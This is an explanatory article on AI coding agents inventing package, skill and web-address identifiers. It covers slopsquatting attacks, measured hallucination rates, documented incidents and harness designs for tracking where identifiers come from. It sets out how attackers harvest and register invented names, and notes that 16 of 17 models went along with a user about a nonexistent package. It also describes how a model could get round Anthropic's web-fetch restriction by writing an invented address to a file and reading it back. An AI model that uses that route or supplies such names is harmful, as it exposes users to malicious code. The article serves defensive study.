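# Should AI agents verify the identifiers they generate before acting on them?

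## What an identifier is and how an agent comes to invent one

An identifier is a string that refers to one thing a computer can act on, such as a software package, a web address, a version number, a file path or the ID of a server in a cloud account. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. Agents install packages, copy code repositories, open web pages and edit files, and each of these actions needs an exact name. Sometimes the agent has read that name during its work, and sometimes the model has produced it from memory. A name produced from memory may refer to nothing, or to something the user did not want.

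Most research on the problem concerns packages. A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install by name from a registry, a public index such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either of these registries, and that neither reviews first uploads.

### From a request to running code

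Suppose a user tells a coding agent: "add a library that reads tables from PDFs".

1. The harness, which is the software around the model that executes its tool calls and sets its permissions, passes the request to the model. The request describes a need and contains no package name.
2. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Part of this text is a command: `pip install`, followed by a name. The program pip is Python's standard package manager.
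3. The harness treats the command as a tool call and, if the permissions allow it, runs it.
4. pip sends the name to PyPI, which returns either the files of the package with that name or a "not found" error.
5. pip downloads the package and everything the package depends on. One install command can bring in hundreds of packages this way, according to Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*. Some packages run code of their own during installation, and the others run when the program first uses them.

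The model chooses the name in step 2. No later step compares the name with the request, because pip and PyPI receive only the name and not the sentence about PDFs. If the agent had searched PyPI first, the model would only have had to copy the name from the search results.

In Rust, naming a package in the source code is not enough to download it (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*). The project must also declare the package, called a "crate" in Rust, in its dependency file. Once it does, the package's build script and macros can run while the program compiles, before anyone starts it.

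### Why plausible names turn out not to exist

A language model learns from its training text which tokens tend to follow which. Package names are short, draw on a small stock of parts and follow conventions, so a likely sequence of parts may be a real name or only look like one. Unless the agent uses a tool, it doesn't check a registry as it produces the text. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When asked for Python packages for working with a European weather centre's software, the model listed real packages, including `cffi`, alongside names that nobody had published.

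Randomness in sampling can add errors, but often the false name is the model's most probable output. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) restricted several models to their most probable tokens, and the share of invented names rose slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, also produced more invented names in their Python tests, but Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature in Rust.

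Models often produce a false package name by confusing a package with a module. A module is the unit that a program imports, and its name need not match the name of the package that contains it. This difference matters for the PDF request, because Camelot, a Python library that reads tables from PDFs, has the package name `camelot-py` but is imported as `camelot`. A model that has seen many import lines may well put the module's name after `pip install`. Models have also confused commands with packages. According to the security company Aikido, they kept suggesting `huggingface-cli` as a package, although it is a command that comes from the package `huggingface_hub`, installed with an option. Churilov suggests that models from different companies learn the same mistake from tutorials and forum posts that use such informal names. Researchers can also confuse module names with package names.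 Of the names that Churilov first listed as invented by all five models in the study, 26 turned out to be correct import statements.

Models also stretch naming conventions too far. On npm, a name can begin with a scope, an @ sign followed by the owner's name. Code written for the web framework Ember imports `@ember/service`, but Ember ships that module only inside its main package, so a command to install it by that name fails. Another route is the merging of two real names. `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod` both exist, and Aikido traces the invented `react-codeshift` to a blend of them. (Researchers have since registered both `huggingface-cli` and `react-codeshift` to keep attackers out or to study the effect.)

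Some invented names are real names with small errors. In Rust, excluding confusions with modules, Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of invented names were within five single-character edits of an existing package, and a third were only missing a hyphen. These figures are rough, since five of the ten most frequent names in the study are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, probably from a tab character that the extraction program misread. In Python, by contrast, Spracklen and colleagues found that nearly half of the invented names were six or more edits away from any real package. Even a close match is weak evidence that the model misremembered a real name, because registries are so full that many invented names will be close to a real one anyway. Churilov counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, and 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented are within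 two edits of a real one.

Names also cross over from other languages. Of the invented Python names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages.

The age of the training data also matters. A model cannot recall a package that appeared after its training ended, and all 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python invented more names when the question concerned recently popular topics. Deleted packages, an early suspected cause, accounted for only 0.17% of the invented names in the same study.

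### Where an identifier can come from

An identifier can enter a session in five ways.

| Origin | In the PDF example | Source in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Given by the user | The user writes "use pdfplumber" | The user's message |
| Retrieved | The agent searches PyPI and copies `camelot-py` from the result | The search result |
| Assembled from retrieved parts | The agent reads a project's web address and adds a guessed file name to it | For the parts only |
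| Recalled correctly | The model writes `pip install pdfplumber` from memory | None |
| Invented | The model joins "pdf", "table" and a common ending into a name nobody has published | None |

An identifier is self-generated if the model produced it without a source in the session, whether it is right or wrong. Correctly recalled names and invented ones look alike when the model writes them, and only something outside the model's memory can settle which are wrong. Most are right. Churilov put programming questions to five recent models that could not look anything up, and 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. A rule that rejected every self-generated name would therefore reject roughly 19 to 27 existing packages for each invented one, depending on the model.

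A name that has a source can also be wrong, because users can be mistaken and models tend to go along with them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test in which a user under deadline pressure asks for help with an npm package that does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 treated the package as real. The largest model supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. In another case from the paper, a model credited a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the reader another reason not to look it up.

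A name that an agent retrieves may still have been invented by a model. Charlie Eriksen, the researcher who registered `react-codeshift`, reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name was already in 237 code repositories. It had spread through skill files, which are instructions that agents load for particular tasks. An agent that copied the name from such a file was reporting its source accurately, even though a model had invented the name. Similarly, if an agent writes an invented name into a project file and reads the file back an hour later, the name is still invented, because its only source is the agent's own earlier output.

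The true part of an assembled identifier can make the false part seem credible. Packages for the Go language are named by web addresses, many of them on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses models produced for Go packages were false, because the models got the host right but made up the repository. Those models were working from memory, but a guessed ending is no more reliable when the beginning comes from a real page.

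### What can happen when the agent acts

If the name is right, the right thing answers. `camelot-py` arrives and reads the tables.

If no package has the name, pip reports an error and no package code runs. The mistake does little harm and is easy to see, although the agent may well try again with a second name from memory.

An invented identifier is harder to notice when it refers to a real but wrong thing. `pip install camelot` succeeds because PyPI also holds an older, unrelated package of that name, a framework for building desktop applications. The error surfaces only when the program calls a PDF function that the package does not have. Neupane and colleagues note that even a wrong but non-malicious package wastes time and may carry old security flaws, since many lookalike packages lag behind in updates. Outside package registries, this can be the most damaging outcome, because a command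 to delete a server can delete the wrong one if the ID is real.

An invented identifier can also resolve to something malicious, if an attacker has published it under a name that models tend to invent. A malicious package may even do what it advertises, so working code doesn't prove that the package is safe.

An existence check tests whether an identifier refers to anything, so it catches only identifiers that refer to nothing. Telling the right thing from a wrong or hostile one requires an identity check, which tests whether the identifier refers to what the user meant. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) calls it a dangerous misconception that a list of existing packages can fully prevent these attacks, because the invented name is on the list once an attacker has registered it.

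The same name can also produce a harmless error one day and install hostile code the next, even if the model and the request stay the same. Some names are safe from this. In Go, an invented address often points to a missing repository under an existing user's account, where outsiders cannot publish. The registry for Microsoft's .NET platform reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" for their owners. Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, found many invented names of both kinds.

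### Slopsquatting and its older relatives

Attackers exploited mistaken names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, they register a name one or two keystrokes away from a popular package's and wait for a typo. Typosquatting is one form of package confusion, in which a developer installs the wrong package because of its name. Neupane and colleagues sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 categories and found that many relied on meaning rather than typing errors, for instance by using a synonym or reversing two words.

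Dependency confusion requires no human error. The developer's file contains the correct package name, but the package manager looks it up in the wrong place. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry and also use packages from a public one. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider could publish a package on the public registry under the same name as an internal one. Depending on its settings, the company's package manager would then fetch the outsider's version, typically because it had a higher version number.

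The variant that depends on language models dates from June 2023, when Bar Lanyado's *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* described "AI package hallucination". Lanyado asked ChatGPT common programming questions, collected the recommended packages that did not exist, and published a harmless package under one of those names. When a simulated user later asked a similar question, ChatGPT recommended the name again, and this time the installation worked.

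The shorter word, "slopsquatting", came almost two years later, in April 2025. It comes from "slop", a dismissive word for low-quality AI output. Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, were discussing registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist. Such logs show which invented names people are trying to install, and so which ones would be worth registering. Nesbitt said the practice needed a name, Larson proposed "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. By 8 April the security company Socket had published an explainer, Gooding's *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025), which credits them both.

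Slopsquatting differs from other package-name attacks in that a model invents the wrong name. A typosquatter has to guess how people mistype, and an attacker who uses dependency confusion has to find out what a company calls its internal packages. A slopsquatter can ask ordinary programming questions of the same models that developers use and note which package names in the answers do not exist. Tools that look for typosquatting are also less effective against slopsquatting, because they compare a new package's name with the names of popular ones, and many of the names that models invent resemble no popular package.

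## How often models invent package and skill names, and what has followed

Published rates of invented package names range from under 4% to nearly 50%. Most of this variation is because small open models invent far more names than large recent ones. The rates also differ because researchers may count every mention of a package, only distinct names, or whole answers.

### The 2024 baseline

The usual baseline for later studies is the work of Spracklen and colleagues, who ran their tests in the first half of 2024 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They put about 19,000 Python questions to each of 16 models, and as many JavaScript questions to 14 of them. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples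 in all.

The researchers collected package names from each sample in three ways. They read any install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also showed the model its own code and asked which packages it needed, and they repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the PyPI and npm package lists of 10 January 2024. They would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it, so the true rates may be a little higher.

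The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the 13 open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, while the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%. The overall 19.7% therefore mostly reflects open models from early 2024, about half of which had seven billion parameters or fewer. People still cite it as a fact about AI in general, as in the headline of Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026).

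An attacker gains from registering an invented name only if models produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, some of the time in 18%, and never in 39%. A defender can therefore find the recurring names in advance by asking the same questions, but no list will contain the one-off errors. Most invented names (81% of the distinct ones) appeared in only one model's output.

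The models that named the widest variety of packages tended to invent the most. Those that kept to a small set of well-known packages invented fewer and scored higher on a code quality benchmark.

### The same questions in 2026

In late April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the same questions, without access to search or any other tool, and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name, % | Answers without usable code, % |
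|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The differences per mention among the last three models in the table are not statistically significant.

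These figures come from the paper's fourth version (November 2026), for which Churilov rechecked every name on the live registries. Earlier versions put invented names at 4.62 to 6.10% of mentions and reported 127 names that all five models invented. Those numbers still circulate because articles such as 張's *幽靈依賴* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from October, appeared before the correction.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now invents packages about as often as the commercial models do, but small open models still invent them more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named across all the languages in the test. A team that runs a small model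 on its own machines should expect rates like these rather than the 4 or 5% in the table.

In the same study, the rate of invented packages depended on what counted as invented. Models sometimes list modules from Python's standard library as packages, though these come with Python and need no installation. When the researchers counted these modules as invented, the Python rate rose from 24.7% to 32.3%.

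It is harder to say whether the best models have improved since 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63% is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the 2026 rates too low. Churilov's method also raises the rates, because it still counts some correct import statements as invented packages when the module's name differs from the package's and the mapping used to match them has no entry.

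All five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's more varied naming styles give models more ways to go wrong, but did not test this. Questions written by a language model also led to more invented names than questions from Stack Overflow, about 5% of mentions compared with 2 to 3%. A test that uses only popular forum questions will therefore probably underestimate the rate for unusual tasks.

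The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). A blocklist of these names would have stopped a large part of the errors on these questions, though it would have missed more than half. Outsiders cannot register some of the 104, because four of the npm names are in a scope that belongs to the Ember project and PyPI prohibits some names.

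None of these rates is for agents. An agent that searches PyPI before installing anything may invent far fewer names than the models in the table, while one that works from memory may do no better. Churilov left agents out for this reason. The largest test that includes agents concerns skills.

### Invented skill names

Skills, the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, have their own registries. Anthropic published the SKILL.md format in December 2025, and one registry, SkillsMP, already lists more than 1.7 million skills. Nobody can read through a catalogue that large, so users often ask the agent which skill to install. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often the agent names a skill that nobody has published.

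The researchers used 15,000 prompts. Of these, 5,000 were real questions from developer forums, many of which had no matching skill. The other 10,000 came from the descriptions of popular skills, so a right answer always existed. They sent the prompts to 12 configurations: four models on their own and eight agents, including Claude Code and Codex. All but one could search the web, and the researchers instructed them all to return an empty list if they were unsure. A name counted as invented only if it appeared in no skill registry and no SKILL.md file on GitHub.

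Every configuration invented names, at rates from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini on its own to 62.0% for the agent OpenCode running a model with eight billion parameters. The agents averaged 36.9% and the models on their own 36.0%. Forum questions led to invented names more often than descriptions of existing skills did, at 43.1% against 29.4%.

One reason is that most of the models finished training before the skill format existed, so they had no skill names to remember. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, still reached 36.7% without search. Web search helped little because models tend to turn a task into a plausible name, and searching for that phrase brings up plenty of pages about the task. The agent takes these pages as confirmation, although none of them shows that a skill of that name exists.

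These percentages can't be compared with the package rates above, although the paper sets them side by side, because Yuan and colleagues counted distinct names. If an agent recommended one real skill a hundred times and one invented skill once, its rate by this measure would be 50%. Claude Code's rate of 34.6% comes from 81 invented names among 234 distinct names, and it named no skill for 90.9% of the prompts. A user would therefore have met an invented skill much less often than the rate suggests.

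The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338 invented names, but elsewhere it gives 5,669 distinct names, of which only 410 came from more than one configuration. Even if all 12 had produced each of those 410, the counts could not add up to much more than 10,000. The two sets of figures must come from different selections of names, so the finding that every configuration invents skills is more reliable than the exact totals.

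As with packages, some models invent the same names repeatedly. The researchers asked seven configurations 500 of the questions ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names for a question, its most frequent one appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten answers, compared with 1.5 to 2 for the open models. The 500 most frequent names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations in this test, which suggests that registries could reserve such names in advance. The share would be smaller in real use, where people ask far more than 500 different questions.

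To see whether an agent would install such a skill, Yuan and colleagues published a harmless one on GitHub under a name that Claude Code kept inventing. When they asked the original question again in an isolated environment, Claude Code recommended the name. They then told it to install the skill, and it searched GitHub, found theirs and installed it. This shows that Claude Code can recommend an invented name and then, if the user asks, install a skill that someone else has published under it. The test doesn't show how often real users would agree to the installation.

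The most effective remedy was to give the model real names to choose from. The researchers tested this on four open models by adding the ten most relevant entries from an index of existing skills before each question, and the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. However, the models named the right skill for at most 16% of the prompts that had one. In most other cases, they named a real skill that did something else or gave no name at all, so checking whether the names existed would have caught few of these errors.

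### How many invented names get registered

Churilov looked up the 2,282 invented package names again in November 2026, just over six months after the models produced them. By then people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%.

One of the 25 had carried malware, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. Two others were empty, and the owner of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files of the remaining 22, so they may be ordinary new projects, precautions by researchers, or undetected attacks.

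The list of names that all five models had invented was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. Over that time people registered 1 of the 104 names on the current list, and 24 of the 2,178 that had never been public. In the main comparison, between names of similar frequency and length, they registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The groups were so small that the test could have reliably detected only a jump from 1% to about 10%, but the result still counts against the idea that attackers rush to register the names on any list they can find.

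More often, the models suggested package names that had hosted malware the registries had already removed. They suggested at least 23 such names, including 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The npm names now lead to harmless placeholders. Nobody knows whether the attackers chose these names because models suggest them, and some may have been ordinary typosquats aimed at people.

### Two invented names that people and agents installed

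The first well-documented case was a test by Bar Lanyado, whose 2023 experiment gave the problem its name. In early 2024 he noticed that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli` as a Python package, and he uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that it received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. The technology company Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

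The package was empty, so it harmed nobody. The test showed that a package with an invented name can be installed on many machines, and that people copy the name into documents that others then trust. The download count does not separate installations that followed a model's advice from those that followed a page like Alibaba's.

In the second case, nobody planted the name. Eriksen was searching code repositories for commands that use npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step, and checking whether the packages existed. `react-codeshift` did not. He traced the name to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of them told agents to run the package. Other users copied the repository, one of them into more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody translated the skill into Japanese.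 By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name, none of them well known.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026. A new package that nobody uses usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one had about 74 on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. The counts are consistent with that, although npm does not record who downloads a package. Again there was no harm, because the package was an empty placeholder. If an attacker had registered the name first, their code would have run on a few machines a day.

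Press accounts have exaggerated this case. The 237 repositories contained the package's name, but 張 incorrectly reports that they automatically downloaded the package within a few weeks. After the first day, it was downloaded about a dozen times in the period Eriksen describes.

### Malicious packages and the slopsquatting label

To confirm a slopsquatting attack, an investigator would have to show that a model invents the name, that the attacker chose it for that reason, and that somebody installed the package on a model's advice. No case made public by early December 2026 establishes all three points, though several come close on one or two.

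In October 2025 the security company Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a group of 126 npm packages that stole developers' passwords and access tokens. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* reports more than 86,000 downloads and attributes the campaign's reach to slopsquatting. With that many downloads, some of the packages very probably reached real developers, but the download count does not show whether a model had recommended the packages to them.

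Durnas describes a smaller case, the npm package `unused-imports`, which contained malware until npm took it over. Its name is a plausible short form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real package. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas calls it potentially intentional slopsquatting but says Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended. Old documentation or another package's dependency list could also explain the downloads.

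The incident that drew the most alarm came in August 2026, when someone published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages downloaded a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The download ran when a developer's code first loaded the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. The headline of the first report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, presents the use of invented names as fact, but the text says only that the names "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) kept that uncertainty by quoting the sentence, while Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) stated as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

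Other companies that studied the same packages described them differently. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* found that the attacker had built many of the names by joining a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), to other words. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* summarises the campaign without mentioning slopsquatting, and ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) calls the method typosquatting. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype shows a model suggesting any of the names. Names built from a few recurring terms look more like a script's output than names collected from models' mistakes, so the campaign is weak evidence that attackers use names that models invent.

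The closest account to a full attack is a near miss at the software company Softjourn. Churchill writes that a coding agent recommended a package with an invented name to an engineer there, and that an attacker had registered the name and put malicious code in the package. Softjourn requires staff to check every package an AI recommends. The engineer looked at the source repository, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. The story is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the engineer caught the package by looking briefly at its history and would have missed it by checking only that it existed.

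Some reports also use the word for attacks that work differently. 張 includes PromptMink, a campaign by a group linked to North Korea that has been active since September 2025. The group publishes malicious packages with persuasive documentation so that models will recommend them. These packages are real, so the model has not invented anything. Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) does concern invented names, including those of repositories that agents clone, but it reports a demonstration by researchers, not a botnet that anyone has found.

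Attackers may also be able to cause these mistakes deliberately. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction file that looks harmless can make a model invent more package names.

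## Recording where each identifier came from

A provenance record lists each identifier in a session and where it first appeared. The harness can use it to tell whether the agent copied a package name from a search result or the model produced it. An ordinary log doesn't record where identifiers came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing agents, that a log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model.

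The harness should record where each identifier came from because every message and tool call passes through it. The agent's own account of its sources is less reliable because the same model that invents identifiers could also invent their sources.

At least one commercial tool already applies a simple rule of this kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, its Claude models can use the tool to open only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, not ones they generate themselves. Anthropic uses the rule to stop a hijacked model from sending private data to an attacker inside a web address, but it also blocks invented addresses. Willison (2025) had hoped for a stricter rule that allowed only addresses from the user.

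### Building the record

The harness can build the record in six steps.

1. It saves every user message and tool result in full, before anything shortens them. It also saves the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the project's settings, which often contain default values.
2. It extracts the identifiers from each text, using search patterns for free text and field names for structured results.
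3. It normalises each identifier according to its type and keeps the original spelling too. PyPI ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike, so `Camelot_Py` becomes `camelot-py`. For a web address, the harness puts the domain in lower case and expands relative links. For a file, it works out the absolute path.
4. If the identifier is new, the harness stores its type, its source, the time and who wrote the source. If the identifier is already in the record, the harness adds the new appearance and leaves the first source unchanged.
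5. Before each tool call runs, the harness extracts the identifiers from the arguments in the same way and looks each one up.
6. If an identifier has no match, the harness tags it as self-generated and adds it to the record, with this call as its first appearance.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' actions against rules, includes a small working version of this check. It uses search patterns to pick out the identifiers, file paths and numbers in an agent's final answer, and requires each to have appeared in some tool output. To stop a bad install, a harness has to run the same comparison earlier, on the arguments of the tool call.

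A normalisation rule that suits one type of identifier can be wrong for another. On most Linux machines, `Report.csv` and `report.csv` are different files, so a harness that ignored case would match an invented `Report.csv` to a real `report.csv`.

Shell commands make step 5 harder. One `pip install` command can include several package names, while `pip install -r requirements.txt` takes them all from a file, so the harness has to read that file too. A script can also build a name while it runs, and then the full name never appears in the command.

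Another design avoids some of the matching. In *ToolLIFT* (2026), a method for training models to plan tool use, the model writes a reference to an earlier tool's output instead of retyping the value, so the source is explicit. This works well for server IDs and other values that only a tool can supply, but it can't provide a source for a package name that the model recalls.

### What a match does and does not prove

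An identifier can easily be correct even when text matching finds no source for it. The model may have inferred or remembered it, for instance. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text matching to sort the values that agents pass to tools. On FinTrace, a benchmark of financial queries, 97.5% of the values that appeared in the visible conversation were correct, compared with 45% of those with no source that the matching rules could find. The 45% is not a rate to expect in practice, because the benchmark's wrong calls are correct calls with one argument changed by rule.

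Some systems do not account for identifiers that are correct but cannot be traced. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, instructs the model that reviews tool calls to treat an argument as hallucinated if the model cannot trace it to a user message or a tool output. For package names, such a rule would reject far more real packages than invented ones, so a missing match is a good reason to check a name but not to reject it.

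A match doesn't prove that the identifier is right either. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a user picks a museum from a list of search results. The next tool needs the museum's Wikidata identifier, `Q123456`, but a model passes `museum_001`, a local ID from the same search result. A text matcher would tag both IDs as retrieved. If the record also stores each value's field name, the harness can detect that the tool received the wrong kind of ID.

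### Partial and accidental matches

An agent can add a made-up ending to the real beginning of an identifier. Suppose a search returns `https://docs.example.org/start`, and the agent then tries to open `https://docs.example.org/api/tables`. Only the domain came from the search. The harness should tag the domain and path separately and treat the whole address as self-generated. A repository address needs separate tags for the host, owner and repository name, and a package with a version number needs separate tags for the name and version.

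Some identifiers that an agent joins from parts are sound. For example, an agent that lists the folder `src`, sees `main.py` and then edits `src/main.py` hasn't guessed the path, even though the full path never appeared. The harness can avoid a false alarm by storing the full path of every file when it processes the listing.

Short names cause the opposite error, a false match, because many packages are named after ordinary words, such as `requests`, `click` and `rich`. If a user writes "the server should handle more requests", a plain text search will wrongly count that sentence as a source for the package `requests`. The harness should match whole names and accept only the right types of source. An install command, a dependency file or a registry entry can be the source of a package name, but a word in a sentence usually can't.

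The type also matters when the user does mean a piece of software. A user who asks for "Camelot" to read tables from PDFs has named the project, whose package is `camelot-py`. If the agent then runs `pip install camelot`, a simple matcher will report that the user supplied the name, and the agent will install the unrelated framework without a check. A typed record would list "Camelot" as a project name and tag the package name `camelot` as self-generated.

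Sometimes several sources could have supplied an identifier, and the harness cannot determine which one the agent used. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, keep all the candidate sources and act on the least trusted one.

### When an agent reads back its own invention

When an agent writes an invented package name into `requirements.txt` and later reads the file back, the name appears in a tool result. A simple matcher finds it there and tags it as retrieved, so the name doesn't get the check it needs.

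A name that an agent generated can quickly come back to it from another source. When pip cannot find a package, its error message repeats the name. Many search pages repeat the query. A user may reply "yes, install that one" and paste the name from the agent's suggestion. That reply gives the agent permission to install the package, but it is not evidence that the package exists.

The table follows one session. A stands for a package name that the model made up. The naive matcher accepts any text in its current context as a source, and it accepts a web address if its domain has already appeared.

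| Step | What happens | Identifier | Naive tag | Correct tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a library that reads tables from PDFs and mentions that the project uses `pypdf` | `pypdf` | Given by the user | Given by the user |
| 2 | The agent searches PyPI and finds `camelot-py` | `camelot-py` | Retrieved | Retrieved |
| 3 | The agent opens a guessed page on the project's documentation site | Web address | Retrieved | Domain retrieved, path self-generated |
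| 4 | The agent writes `camelot-py` and A into `requirements.txt` | A | Self-generated | Self-generated |
| 5 | The session grows long, and the harness replaces steps 1 to 4 with a summary by the model | A | Retrieved, from the summary | Self-generated at step 4 |
| 6 | The agent reads `requirements.txt` and runs `pip install` with A | A | Retrieved, from the file | Self-generated at step 4 |
| 7 | The install fails, and the agent asks a second agent to get A working | A | Given by the user, as the second agent sees it | Self-generated at step 4 by the first agent |

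The naive matcher correctly tags A as self-generated at step 4 but later loses that tag, because it looks only for the latest text that contains the name. The main fix is to keep the earliest origin. Once the harness has tagged A as self-generated, the tag stays the same even if A later appears in a file, an error message or a summary.

This is not enough if the harness missed the identifier's first appearance, for example because a script assembled the name or because the agent wrote the file in an earlier session. The harness should therefore also record which text the agent added to each file or memory entry. Any identifier in that text keeps the agent as its source when something reads it back. If the agent edits an existing file, the harness can compare the versions before and after the edit, so that names the user's team put there keep their original source.

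In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) gives a formal argument for recording the origin of a memory entry when it is written. Louck studied attackers who plant text that an agent saves and acts on in a later session. In Louck's design, the software labels each entry by the channel it arrived on, never by its content, and treats the agent's own writes as a separate channel. A note the agent makes from untrusted text stays untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. A tool's output also takes the lowest trust level among its inputs, which would cover an error message that repeats an invented name.

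Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system. He found that a rule can fail if it relies on the text itself, or on a link to the source that rewriting can break. This happens when the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. Package names are easier to track than instructions because a name must keep its exact spelling to work, so the harness can still look it up after the agent rewords the sentence around it.

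Louck's trust levels rank the agent's own text above text from unknown websites. That makes sense for defending against attackers, but the agent's own text is the most likely source of invented names, so the levels alone aren't enough. The record needs one label for whether an outsider could have written a text and another for whether the model produced the name.

The harness can keep a name's earliest origin and still record later reasons to trust it. It can store the result of a check, with its date, in a separate field, and note when the name turns up independently. If the model recalls `pdfplumber`, and a later search for "Python PDF tables" returns the same name, that result is evidence for the name because the query did not contain it. A search for "pdfplumber" would be weaker evidence, since the result might only repeat the query.

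Anthropic's tool for opening web pages refuses addresses that come from Anthropic's own code-execution and shell tools, so Claude cannot print an invented address in that shell and then open it. But the tool accepts addresses from client-side tools, which run on the developer's systems, so Claude could write an invented address to a file, read the file with one of those tools, and then open the address. Newer Anthropic documentation describes a setting that blocks addresses seen only in the results of client-side tools. This prevents that, but it also blocks real addresses that Claude reads the same way, such as those in a project's own instructions.

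A record made during a session can't show what happened before the session, so `react-codeshift` would still be tagged "retrieved" if an agent copied it from somebody else's skill file.

### Summaries, memories and other agents

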